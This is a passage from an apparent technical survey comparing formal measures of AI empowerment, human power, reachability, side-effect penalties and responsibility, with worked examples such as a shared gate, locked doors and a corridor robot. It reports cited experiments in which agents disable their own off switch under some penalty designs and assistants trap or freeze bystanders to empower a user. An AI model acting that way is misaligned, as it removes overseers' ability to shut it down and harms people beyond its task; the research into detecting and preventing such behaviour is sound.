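With the richer sensors, b's empowerment in bits equals its influence. The same is true of a voter who can see all the other votes. If the others vote by tossing coins, that voter's empowerment is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. With the poorer sensors, weak influence gives b almost no empowerment. When a rarely delegates, b's empowerment is roughly proportional to the square of its influence, so halving the chance of delegation cuts b's empowerment to about a quarter.

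Better sensors don't change what b can do to the gate. Salge and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent can push a box around a grid. If the agent senses only its own position, its empowerment is the same everywhere. If it can also sense the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, even though its actions have the same effects as before. They see this as a strength, because empowerment is supposed to combine control with the ability to perceive it. But it is a weakness in a safety measure, because a system can affect things it can't sense.

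### Counting attainable goals

Empowerment doesn't depend on whether any of the results are worth having. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a replacement based on goals. They start with a wide range of goals that a person might have, each represented by the set of states in which it holds. A person's *capability* C(g) for a goal g is the probability of reaching it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. *Individual power* combines these capabilities:

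Individual power = log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over all possible goals g.

The assistant needs a model of how the person would behave with each goal, but it doesn't need to know which goal the person has. A person who can choose any one of k goals and attain it with certainty has a power of log₂ k, the same as their empowerment in a deterministic world with k outcomes.

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability counts. Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom under which power rises when some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, and show that this requires ζ to be greater than 1. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes. The first choice gives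 a sum of 2. The second gives 4 × (1/2)^ζ, which is 2 if ζ = 1 but only 1 if ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend. With ζ = 2, the certain choice is worth 1 bit and the choice between coin tosses is worth 0 bits.

This moves the measure partway from influence towards forcing. It gives a 60% chance some weight, whereas zero-error capacity gives it none, but less than 60% of the weight it gives a certainty.

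The gate example shows a drawback of individual power. Suppose "open" and "closed" are the only goals, ζ = 2, and there is no discount. Under a's one-third policy, b can attain either goal with probability 2/3 in scenario 1. The sum is 8/9, so b's individual power is −0.17 bits. In scenario 2, b's capabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, so its power is −0.85 bits, which is rightly lower. But if the gate has rusted shut, b is certain to attain "closed" and can never attain "open", so its power is 0. A robot that can change nothing therefore scores higher than one whose command matters a third of the time. This happens because individual power counts all attainable goals, including those that would come about anyway, so it includes luck, as POWER does.

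The human model makes the measure sensitive to mistakes, which empowerment ignores. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want from a menu as any one of the others. With ζ = 2, their individual power is highest when the menu has 19 options. Further options lower it by causing more errors, but a robot maximising empowerment would keep adding them. A robot maximising individual power would sometimes ask a person to confirm an order. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, where the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot asks once.

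In the earlier version, Heitzig and Potham also modeled the person as expecting the robot to take the most harmful action that its public commitments have not ruled out. They say they chose this assumption for its effect on the robot, not for its realism. A robot built to raise this score has a reason to make binding promises, because each one removes a bad possibility that the person would otherwise guard against.

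### From attained goals to empowerment

Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig connected the two measures in November 2026, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They consider a person who has one of N equally likely goals and an assistant that doesn't know which. Between individual power and empowerment they place *goal revelation*, the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. They prove that

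floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

The last of these inequalities is the easiest to prove. *Directed information* is the sum, over time steps, of how much an observer learns about the next state from the person's actions so far, beyond what the observer could learn from the earlier states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate it for the person's actual behaviour. Their version of empowerment is its maximum over every way the person could behave, including ways that react to events as they happen. The actual behaviour is one of these, so its directed information cannot exceed the maximum.

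The argument for the middle inequality is that a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so anything the states reveal about the goal must have passed through those actions. Ordinary mutual information would also count information flowing from states to actions, as when someone watches the weather and writes down whether it was what they had hoped for. Their notes carry information about the weather but don't affect it. Directed information excludes this backward flow.

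The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. If no two goals can be attained together and the person succeeds with average probability c, the observer guesses right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can be if they rarely guess wrong. With an error rate of ε = 1 − c, it gives

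floor = log₂ N − h(ε) − ε log₂(N − 1),

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. For four goals and a success rate of 90%, the floor is 1.37 bits, out of a possible 2. If the person succeeds only 25% of the time, no better than chance, it is 0. The floor rises with individual power, so an assistant that raises individual power also raises the least that an observer could learn about the person's goal.

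In the gate example, if b is equally likely to want the gate open or closed and commands whatever it wants, all four quantities in the chain equal 0.08 bits under a's one-third policy. In richer environments they can differ greatly, and an assistant that maximises one of the higher quantities may leave the person unable to attain any goal.

### Seven switches and four locked doors

In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' first example, a person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms and wants to enter one of them. There is also a board with seven switches, which the person doesn't care about. The person has three steps and can use each to head for a room, flip a switch or wait. The assistant can either make the doors work and freeze the switches, or make the switches work and lock the doors.

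If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or leave them all alone at each step, which gives eight distinguishable options. Three steps give 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That makes 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.

| | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
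|---|---|---|---|
| switches work, doors locked | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
| doors work, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would lock the doors. More switches or more steps would widen the gap. With ten steps, the scores are 30 bits and 5.4 bits. A person with four possible goals needs at most 2 bits to pursue them, however much capacity the assistant provides.

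The original definition of empowerment, which counts only the final state, gives the same ranking. After three steps the board can be in 64 positions (6 bits), while the person can be in one of four rooms or still in the hub (2.3 bits).

A stricter measure would not prevent this mistake. The environment is deterministic, so the person can force each of the 512 sequences, and the zero-error capacity is also 9 bits. POWER with independent random rewards for every final state would favour the switches too, because the best of 64 random rewards is on average higher than the best of five. All of these measures give a switch's position the same weight as the room a person is in.

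One possible fix is to measure empowerment using only the person's location. The board then scores 0 and the doors score 2.3 bits. This works, but somebody has to decide that location matters and switches don't, and empowerment was supposed to make such judgements about human goals unnecessary.

### The buttons that do the opposite

Goal revelation solves the problem of the switches but has another flaw. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a button for each. Each button works 90% of the time and otherwise leads to a failure that looks the same for both. An observer who sees a success knows what the person wanted, and one who sees a failure learns nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone swaps the wires, and the person, pressing the same button as before, gets the opposite result 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal 90%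 of the time, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, even though the person now never gets what they want.

| | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal | Floor from attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal buttons | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| swapped buttons | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 |

Any measure that stays the same when the goals swap labels fails in the same way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no such measure can guarantee any level of attainment. Only the measures in their chain that start from attained goals protect the person.

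The example assumes that the person keeps pressing the same button. Anyone who noticed the swap could press the other one and succeed 90% of the time. Empowerment allows for every possible behaviour, so it is 0.9 bits either way. The two interfaces therefore offer the same options, and only the person's knowledge of them differs. The mistake is most serious in systems that people use once, or that are too complicated for them to learn. Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan had noticed a version of this problem with scrambled keyboard controls. Their remedy assumes that people send less consistent commands when an interface is confusing, so it adds a reward for consistency.

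Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also offer a way to monitor systems in use, which could help detect gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human control through many small changes. It requires two figures from records of past interactions: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the N possible goals a typical interaction satisfies, intended or not. The second figure gives the rate at which a goal would be satisfied by chance. If people attain 80% of their goals and a typical interaction satisfies two out of ten, the chance rate is only 20%, and goal revelation is at least 1.2 bits. A system that systematically thwarted people would also score above zero, so the score needs careful interpretation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this score, since a system that gains from a measurement has a reason to corrupt it.

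### How often the measures agree

Both of these examples are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could take eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. The person took whichever action was most likely to bring about their goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27.

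In 57.8% of environments, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation. Goal revelation and the floor agreed on the best state in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. Even when the measures disagreed, the loss was usually small. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

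However, the random environments favoured agreement. Every outcome was one of the person's possible goals, so there were no useless switches, and none of the actions had swapped effects. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The results suggest that empowerment is a fair guide when people might want any of the available outcomes, but they don't support relying on it in other cases.

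### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant may correctly raise one person's empowerment and still do harm. At the gate, the easiest way to empower robot b is to jam robot a's controls so that a always delegates. That raises b's empowerment from 0.08 bits to 1 bit and lowers a's from 1 bit to 0.

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found the same effect in assistants that learned by trial and error. Their simulated grids contain an assistant, a user it is supposed to help, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and one can succeed without reducing the other's reward. The assistant has no information about the goals. It learns to maximise an estimate of the user's empowerment, based on what would happen if the user moved at random.

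In one grid, a box trapped the user. The assistant learned to push the box into a hallway, where it shut the bystander in. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped out of the way. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and did so more often as training went on. People in these grids can't walk through one another, so a frozen bystander is probably less likely to get in the user's way. Three other objectives that ignore goals, such as the number of places the user could reach, had similar effects.

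Yang and colleagues then made 110 variations of one layout by moving the goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from blocking the way with the box. All the variations had the same walls and a narrow passage that someone could block, so this result doesn't estimate how often the effect would occur in general. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that a later version of the study found the effect in 27% to 56% of generated environments.

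An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 problem layouts, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also significantly reduced the user's reward. Heitzig and Potham also give extra weight to the people with the least power. With their weights at a moderate setting, no gain for one person who started with 1 bit can justify taking one other person's power from 1 bit to 0. A robot following this rule would not jam a's controls if each robot began with 1 bit, however much b gained.

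### What empowerment is still good for

Empowerment has advantages as a way for an agent to find useful positions. The agent can calculate it from a model of its immediate surroundings, whatever its body or environment, and nobody has to design a reward. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, applied it to a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The calculation used no information about the taxi's job, but empowerment was still higher around a waiting passenger, and around the destination once the passenger was on board, because the taxi could do more there. They also found that an agent that always moves towards higher empowerment will balance a pole from a wide range of starting positions, because a fallen pole leaves it with few options.

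These successes come from tasks in which having more options and doing the job well go together. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal that offers few options, such as a parking space in a corner. The main argument for using empowerment in an assistant is that guessing a person's goals can also go badly wrong. That is a good reason to be cautious about inferred goals, but an assistant that locks the doors to free the switches still risks serving the person badly.

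Empowerment is more useful as an upper limit on what an agent can do. An agent with low empowerment cannot reliably attain many different goals. For example, if an agent with 0.1 bits of empowerment is given one of two mutually exclusive goals, its chance of success, averaged over the two, is at most about 68%. If an AI system's empowerment over some part of the world is exactly zero, nothing it does affects that part. This is the stronger reading of the claim that a system cannot open its own sandbox.

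The channel has to include everything that matters, whether or not the system can sense it, and the people around the system have to behave as the model assumes. For example, robot b has zero empowerment in scenario 1 as long as a never delegates, but gains some as soon as a starts delegating.

A small value above zero is much less reassuring. Suppose a system has one action that causes a disaster 1% of the time and another that never does. Its empowerment over the disaster is only about 0.005 bits, because capacity measures how much information the choice carries, regardless of how bad the outcome would be.

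## Reachability: keeping a system out of unsafe states

Engineers who need to keep a system out of particular states usually work with *reachability* rather than empowerment. They mark some states as unsafe, such as a collision or an overheated reactor, and calculate which other states could lead to them. The result depends on what "could" means, and people use "reachable" in at least three ways.

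A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, in which cell 0 is unsafe. At each step, its controller moves it by at most one cell, and then a disturbance pushes it up to one cell towards cell 0. Only the robot's position at the end of a step counts. The robot starts in cell 1, and we want to know whether cell 4 is reachable.

- Reaching cell 4 is *possible* if some behaviour of the controller and the disturbance together leads there. Three moves up the corridor with no pushes would do it.
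- The controller can *force* a visit to cell 4 if it has a strategy that gets there whatever the disturbance does. It has none here, because a push of one cell cancels each move.
- The controller can reach cell 4 *with some probability* if the disturbance is random. If there is a push on half of the steps, the robot gets there within three steps with probability 1/8, and gets there eventually with probability 1.

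*With a little help from your friends* (2023) describes a game in which two players can reach a goal together, but player 1 cannot force the game to reach it from any other state. The paper's "Joker" moves let player 1 get the other player's help. In the corridor, the controller would need three Joker moves to get from cell 1 to cell 4.

### Working backwards

In a turn-based game, we can work backwards from a target to find every state from which a player can force a visit to it.

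1. Start with the set of target states.
2. Add each state where it is the player's turn and at least one move leads into the set.
3. Add each state where it is the opponent's turn and every move leads into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to add.

Computer scientists call the resulting set the player's *attractor*. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives each state a rank, the round in which it joined the set. The player wins by always moving to a state of lower rank. The calculation is fast. It takes time proportional to the number of possible moves, according to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022).

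The counterpart for safety is the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which a controller can keep the system inside a permitted region forever. When there are disturbances, the kernel is *robust* if the controller's strategy works against every possible disturbance. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines the robust kernel for an epidemic as the set of starting points from which at least one strategy satisfies the constraints in every scenario.

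The procedure for finding the kernel starts with all the safe states. Each round keeps only the states where the controller has an action after which every possible next state is still in the set. The table shows which cells of the corridor remain after each round, first with pushes of up to one cell and then with pushes of up to two.

| Round | Pushes of up to one cell | Pushes of up to two cells |
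|---|---|---|
| start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | no change | 3, 4 |
| 3 | no change | none |

With the smaller pushes, a robot in cell 1 can move to cell 2, and the worst push returns it to cell 1. Every cell from 1 up is therefore in the kernel. With the larger pushes, a robot that moves from cell 1 to cell 2 can be pushed to cell 0, so round 1 removes cell 1. Cell 2 is then unsafe too, because the robot's best move is to cell 3 and the worst push from there sends it to cell 1. The same reasoning removes cells 3 and 4 in the last round, which leaves the kernel empty.

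### Noise and the empty kernel

Now suppose each push is random, one cell 90% of the time and two cells 10% of the time. The kernel is still empty, because its definition covers every possible push, however unlikely.

The choice of controller still greatly affects the chance of failure. If a robot in cell 3 always moves away from cell 0, it fails only after three two-cell pushes, which have a 7% chance of happening within ten steps. If the robot stands still, it is certain to fail within three steps. When only 1% of pushes are two cells, a robot that always moves away has about a one in 9,000 chance of failing within ten steps, but the kernel is still empty. An empty kernel proves that no controller can guarantee safety forever, but it can't be used to compare controllers.

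In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) computed robust viability kernels and empowerment in the same model. An agent moves around a ring, sometimes suffers damage, and can use a limited budget for repairs. A state counts as safe if the agent is undamaged and has some budget left. Tsiokos tried 64 combinations of noise and repair cost, with the chance of damage ranging from 0 to 70%. The kernel contained at most 56 states, and the median empowerment within it was at most 2.32 bits. As noise and repair cost rose, kernel size and median empowerment fell to zero along the same boundary.

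Part of this joint collapse is a matter of definition, because Tsiokos sets empowerment to 0 by convention wherever the kernel is empty. It is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that an agent loses its guarantees and its influence together. A separate comparison in the same work points the other way. Safety there required only some remaining budget, and more noise lowered median empowerment from 1.66 bits to 1.15 but left the kernel at 64 states. The agent had less influence but could still guarantee its own safety from as many states as before.

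### When one side's failure is the other's guarantee

With pushes of up to two cells, the controller cannot force safety from any cell, and a hostile disturbance can force failure from every cell. The second fact follows from the first because finite turn-based games of this kind are *determined*, which means that from every state either one player can force a visit to the target or the other can avoid it for ever.

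The proof comes from the backward calculation. Consider a state that is still outside the attacker's attractor when the attractor stops growing. If it is the attacker's turn, no move leads into the attractor, or step 2 would have added the state. If it is the defender's turn, at least one move stays outside, or step 3 would have added it. The defender can therefore stay outside the attractor for ever and avoid the target, which is inside it. For a safety engineer, a failed search for a guarantee proves that a hostile environment has a winning plan.

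Determinacy can fail when the players move at the same time, as matching pennies shows. The kernel is no harder to define. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) keeps a state if the defender has an action that keeps the system in the set whatever the attacker does at that moment. But the attacker may be unable to force any outcome from states outside the kernel.

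Randomising helps in such games, but it sometimes cannot guarantee success. In a well-known example, one child is hiding behind a wall and wants to run home, while another holds a single snowball. In each round the first child hides or runs, and the second waits or throws. A child who runs during a throw gets hit, but one who runs at any other time gets home, and a throw at a hiding child wastes the snowball. If the hiding child runs with probability 1% in each round, the chance of getting home without being hit is at least 99% against any opponent. Running with probability 0.1% raises it to 99.9%. No strategy makes it 100%, because the opponent can wait for ever if the child never runs, and can otherwise throw in the first round in which the child might run. *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* (2008) notes that, in general, a player trying to reach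 a target can get within any chosen margin of the best probability but may have no strategy that achieves it.

*From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) gives a condition that restores full determinacy. Each state of a concurrent game has a table of the players' simultaneous choices. If every table is determined on its own, meaning that for any set of outcomes either one player can force an outcome in the set or the other can prevent it, then the whole game is determined too. The warehouse gate meets this condition in both scenarios because robot *a* can force either outcome. In a larger two-player game built from such gates, one side would always have a guarantee.

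### Proving the wrong kind of safety

Engineers who prove that vehicles and other continuous systems are safe must also distinguish possible outcomes from unavoidable ones. In *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, Mitchell considers systems with one input, such as a steering command or a gust of wind. A *maximal* reachable set contains the states that the system enters under at least one input, and a *minimal* reachable set contains those it enters under every input.

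If the input is wind, the system is safe only if no wind can bring it to an unsafe state, so the engineer needs the maximal set. The calculation can run either forward from the starting states or backward from the unsafe ones. If the input is steering, the engineer wants to know whether some steering plan avoids the unsafe states, so they need the minimal set and must calculate backward.

Mitchell shows what goes wrong in the forward direction with an example that can be pictured as a vehicle. The vehicle travels right at 1 metre per second and can also move up or down at up to that speed. An obstacle begins 3 metres beyond the front of the area where the vehicle may start, and the obstacle and the starting area are centred on the same line.

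| Height of starting area | Height of obstacle | Can the vehicle avoid it from every start? | Verdict of backward minimal set | Verdict of forward minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 metres | 4 metres | yes | safe | unsafe |
| 4 metres | 8 metres | no | unsafe | safe |

In the second row, a vehicle that starts in the middle of the front edge can climb only 3 metres before it meets an obstacle that extends 4 metres above it. The forward calculation misses the crash because it checks each point of the obstacle separately. For each point there is a steering plan under which no vehicle hits that point, but the vehicle that starts in the middle then hits another part.

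Checking one moment at a time can also give false reassurance, because a steering plan that puts the vehicle clear of the obstacle at that moment may have driven it through the obstacle earlier. The engineer therefore has to check all times up to the horizon together.

Confusing the two kinds of set also ruins a proof. If the input is wind and the engineer uses the minimal set, the proof shows only that the vehicle will be safe if the wind is favorable. The opposite mistake is less dangerous but makes the analysis useless, because every road on which a driver could choose to crash counts as unsafe.

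Many real systems have both a controller and a disturbance. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, complains that researchers use "reachability" for problems with no inputs, one input or two opposed inputs, and proposes the phrase "robust controlled" for the last of these. Problems with opposed inputs are much harder. Researchers had by then analysed a linear system with a billion dimensions and no inputs, while an example with opposed inputs had twelve dimensions. A report that a method "scales to large systems" may therefore be no evidence that it can establish safety against an adversary.

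### Penalising lost options

All of these methods need a list of unsafe states. Designers of AI agents often cannot write one, because they don't foresee everything an agent might damage. A robot with a reward for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty from the agent's reward for making other states harder to reach:

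relative reachability penalty = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Here s is the current state and s′ is a *baseline*, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(x; y) is the highest probability with which the agent could ever reach y from x. A discounted version also accounts for how long that would take.

Suppose an agent could break any of several vases but repair none. Breaking one puts half of all the states out of reach, so the relative reachability penalty is 1/2. Breaking a second raises it to 3/4. A simpler penalty, for being unable to return to the baseline, would reach its maximum after one vase and give the agent no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability still penalizes breaking more vases, but the added penalty halves with each vase, so the tenth adds only 1/1,024.

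Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals. Their method is *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. Its penalty for taking action a in state s is

the sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the highest total reward the agent could then expect if it pursued goal i. They divide this by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing and multiply it by a weight λ, which sets how cautious the agent is. The auxiliary goals need not resemble the designer's real one. In one of their test environments, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

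Both penalties protect the agent's own power, measured as a probability or an expected reward. They treat other people's behaviour only as part of the environment, as POWER does, so neither preserves a guarantee that holds against opposition. Relative reachability penalizes losses of power, while AUP penalizes both losses and gains.

Neither penalty directly protects anyone else's power. Suppose a household robot locks a resident's bedroom door from the outside. The robot can unlock it again, so it can still reach every state, and undiscounted relative reachability gives no penalty. But the resident can no longer leave without the robot's cooperation. AUP would penalise locking the door only to the extent that it changed the robot's own ability to achieve its auxiliary goals.

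### What counts as doing nothing

The choice of baseline causes most of the known failures.

| Baseline | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the starting state | the agent interferes with harmless events | it takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| the state if the agent had never acted | the agent undoes its own good work | it rescues a vase from a belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break |
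| the state if the agent had skipped its latest action | the penalty misses delayed effects | it puts a vase on a belt, and the vase breaks two steps later |

The usual remedy for delayed effects is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing for several more steps. With this addition, an agent using AUP passed all five small grid-world tests that Turner and colleagues ran. An agent using relative reachability, with a baseline in which it had never acted, failed two. It put the rescued vase back on the belt in one and disabled its off switch in the other.

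The second failure occurs because relative reachability penalises only losses. An agent that is switched off can reach nothing, so disabling the switch increases what it can reach compared with the baseline. AUP discourages this because it penalises increases too. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with their baseline and a penalty on increases, so the experiment gives little evidence on whether preserving goals is better than preserving states.

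AUP without the simulation also disabled the switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent is running, and the agent discounts future reward by a factor of 0.996 per step. If it disables the switch now, it can expect a total of 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, which gives 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference between these totals, which is only 1, although the agent would lose nearly all of this reward if it were switched off.

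Doing nothing can itself be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference, so the agent gets no penalty for it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe several further problems:

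- Some tidying up is desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, or the wind may knock over a vase. If the penalty applies in full when the door opens, the agent gains nothing by closing it afterwards.
- In chaotic environments nearly every action changes the future, as when a small movement eventually alters the weather. A heavy penalty then paralyses the agent, while a light one may let through a serious side effect.
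- Some side effects are good. A penalty on change alone cannot separate them from bad ones, so somebody has to specify which changes matter.

Empowerment would not solve the last problem. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy the sushi and put a vase in its place without changing its empowerment.

### Newer methods

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps a version of AUP for agents that are uncertain about the state of the world, but gives higher priority to a separate term for the off switch. That term penalises any action that changes the probability that a human's command to switch off would work. It therefore protects something a person can do, which neither of the original penalties does. Because it penalises increases in that probability as well as decreases, it would also penalise an agent for repairing a faulty switch.

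In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models. The penalty measures how far an action's scores differ from those of a cautious default. Its weight rises after each violation and falls after each safe action, which brings the long-run rate of violations down to a target that the user chooses. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that enough caution eventually prevents violations. However, the guarantee limits only how often violations occur, so a target of 1% allows one violation in a hundred actions, even if that violation is irreversible.

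Researchers have returned to the question of whether an action can be undone, this time for agents built on language models. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file, from those with an exact inverse. *POLAR* (2026) searches backwards through an agent's planned sequence of tool calls. A call with a true inverse keeps its full score, one that the agent can only compensate for loses part of it, and one that permanently uses something up scores 0. Some inverses work only under certain conditions, which *POLAR* checks against a snapshot of the system. If an agent cancels a reservation and someone else then takes the place, the agent can no longer undo the cancellation, even if it could have when the snapshot was taken. An undo that depends on other people is therefore possible, but the agent cannot force it.

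Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, returns to worst-case calculation, applying it to harm suffered by another person. For each action, a backward calculation finds the lowest level of harm that the agent can guarantee not to exceed, assuming the worst possible next state at every step and the agent's best response to it. In the simulated world, someone asks for water with two steps left, and the water is poisoned. If the agent continues its own task, it does no immediate harm but has too little time left to replace the water and serve it. The calculation therefore rules out every action except replacing the water immediately. The trained agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, whereas agents without the lookahead sometimes did.

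The method has the same weakness as the viability kernel. If no action is good enough, Balogh's rule permits whichever actions have the best worst case and lets the agent choose among them according to its own reward. In the corridor with random two-cell pushes, every action has the same worst case, ending up in cell 0. A robot that followed this rule could therefore stand still if doing so gave it more reward.

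## Responsibility: who changed the outcome and who could have prevented it

The measures covered so far describe what an agent could do. Formal definitions of responsibility, which can be used to determine who is responsible when something has gone wrong, divide in much the same way. An agent is responsible under causal definitions if the outcome depended on its action, and under strategic definitions if it could have guaranteed a different outcome.

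### Dependence by degrees

The simplest causal test is the "but-for" test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning votes passes this test. If the candidate wins 11–0, none of the votes passes, because no single vote was pivotal.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern avoid this result by letting other people's actions change first. An agent's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of these changes needed to make the outcome depend on the agent's action. If no changes would make it do so, the degree is 0.

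In the 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch sides before a given voter becomes critical, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, no one else has to switch for a supporter to be critical, so the six supporters each have degree 1, and the five opponents have degree 0. After a 1001–0 vote, each voter has degree 1/501. This measure starts from how the others actually voted, while Penrose-Banzhaf influence averages over all the ways they might have voted. The degrees aren't shares of a whole, since they add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and 6 in the 6–5 vote.

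The choice of permitted changes can produce strange results. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern discusses a 17–2 vote for candidate A over candidate B. Under the older definitions of cause, only A's 17 supporters caused the victory. If the ballot also lists a candidate C, who gets no votes, B's two supporters become causes of A's victory too. This is because if eight of A's supporters had switched to C, A would have led C by 9 to 8, and one of B's supporters could have produced a tie by voting for C.

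Halpern's modified definition permits only contingencies in which some of the other variables stay fixed at their actual values, so B's supporters no longer count as causes of A's victory. In the 11–0 vote, no single vote is a cause, but every set of six votes is. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that each voter would belong to 252 separate causes, and proposes that only one set of six is the actual cause, although nothing determines which one.

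### The power to prevent

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, start from a principle discussed by Harry Frankfurt: people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. They interpret "could have done otherwise" as the ability to guarantee a different outcome, so a coalition is *blamable* for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the coalition had a joint action that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. Having such an action means that the coalition was alpha-effective for the opposite outcome.

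No individual is blamable for the 11–0 result, because no voter alone could have guaranteed the candidate's defeat. Any six voters together could have, so every set of six is blamable. These same sets are the causes under Halpern's modified definition.

The two approaches disagree about the 6–5 vote. The causal definitions pick out the six supporters. Under the strategic definition, any group of six voters is still blamable, even one with all five opponents and one supporter, so each opponent belongs to as many blamable groups as each supporter. This follows from Naumov and Tao's Fairness axiom, under which a coalition that is blamable for an outcome in one play of a game is blamable in every play with that outcome. In a game played once, blame therefore depends on what people had the power to do, and what they actually did matters only because it determines the outcome.

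That is a serious weakness if the purpose is to find out who misbehaved. The definition is better suited to finding out who could have prevented an outcome.

### Three verdicts on a closed gate

Suppose robot *a* delegates in scenario 1 of the gate example, robot *b* commands "close", and the gate should have been open. The outcome depended on *b*, because the gate would have opened if *b* had commanded "open". It also depended on *a*, which could have opened the gate directly. Both robots therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1. But only *a* had an action that guaranteed an open gate, so only *a* is blamable.

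A third definition comes from the logic of "seeing to it that", or *STIT*. In its basic form, an agent sees to an outcome if its action forces that outcome. As with forcing, agents get credit for inevitable outcomes, such as a rusted gate staying closed. The *deliberative* version removes that credit by requiring that the outcome was not already settled.

When the robots act simultaneously, neither one sees to it that the gate is closed. Robot *a* left both results possible by delegating, and *b*'s command would have had no effect if *a* had opened the gate. The verdicts change if *b* learns of the delegation before choosing.

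| Test | The robots act simultaneously | *b* acts after seeing *a* delegate |
|---|---|---|
| the closed gate depended on the robot's action | *a* and *b* | *a* and *b* |
| the robot could have guaranteed an open gate | *a* | *a* and *b* |
| the robot saw to it that the gate closed | neither | *b* |

The second column uses the standard extension of the strategic test to multi-step decisions, which requires only that at some step the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome.

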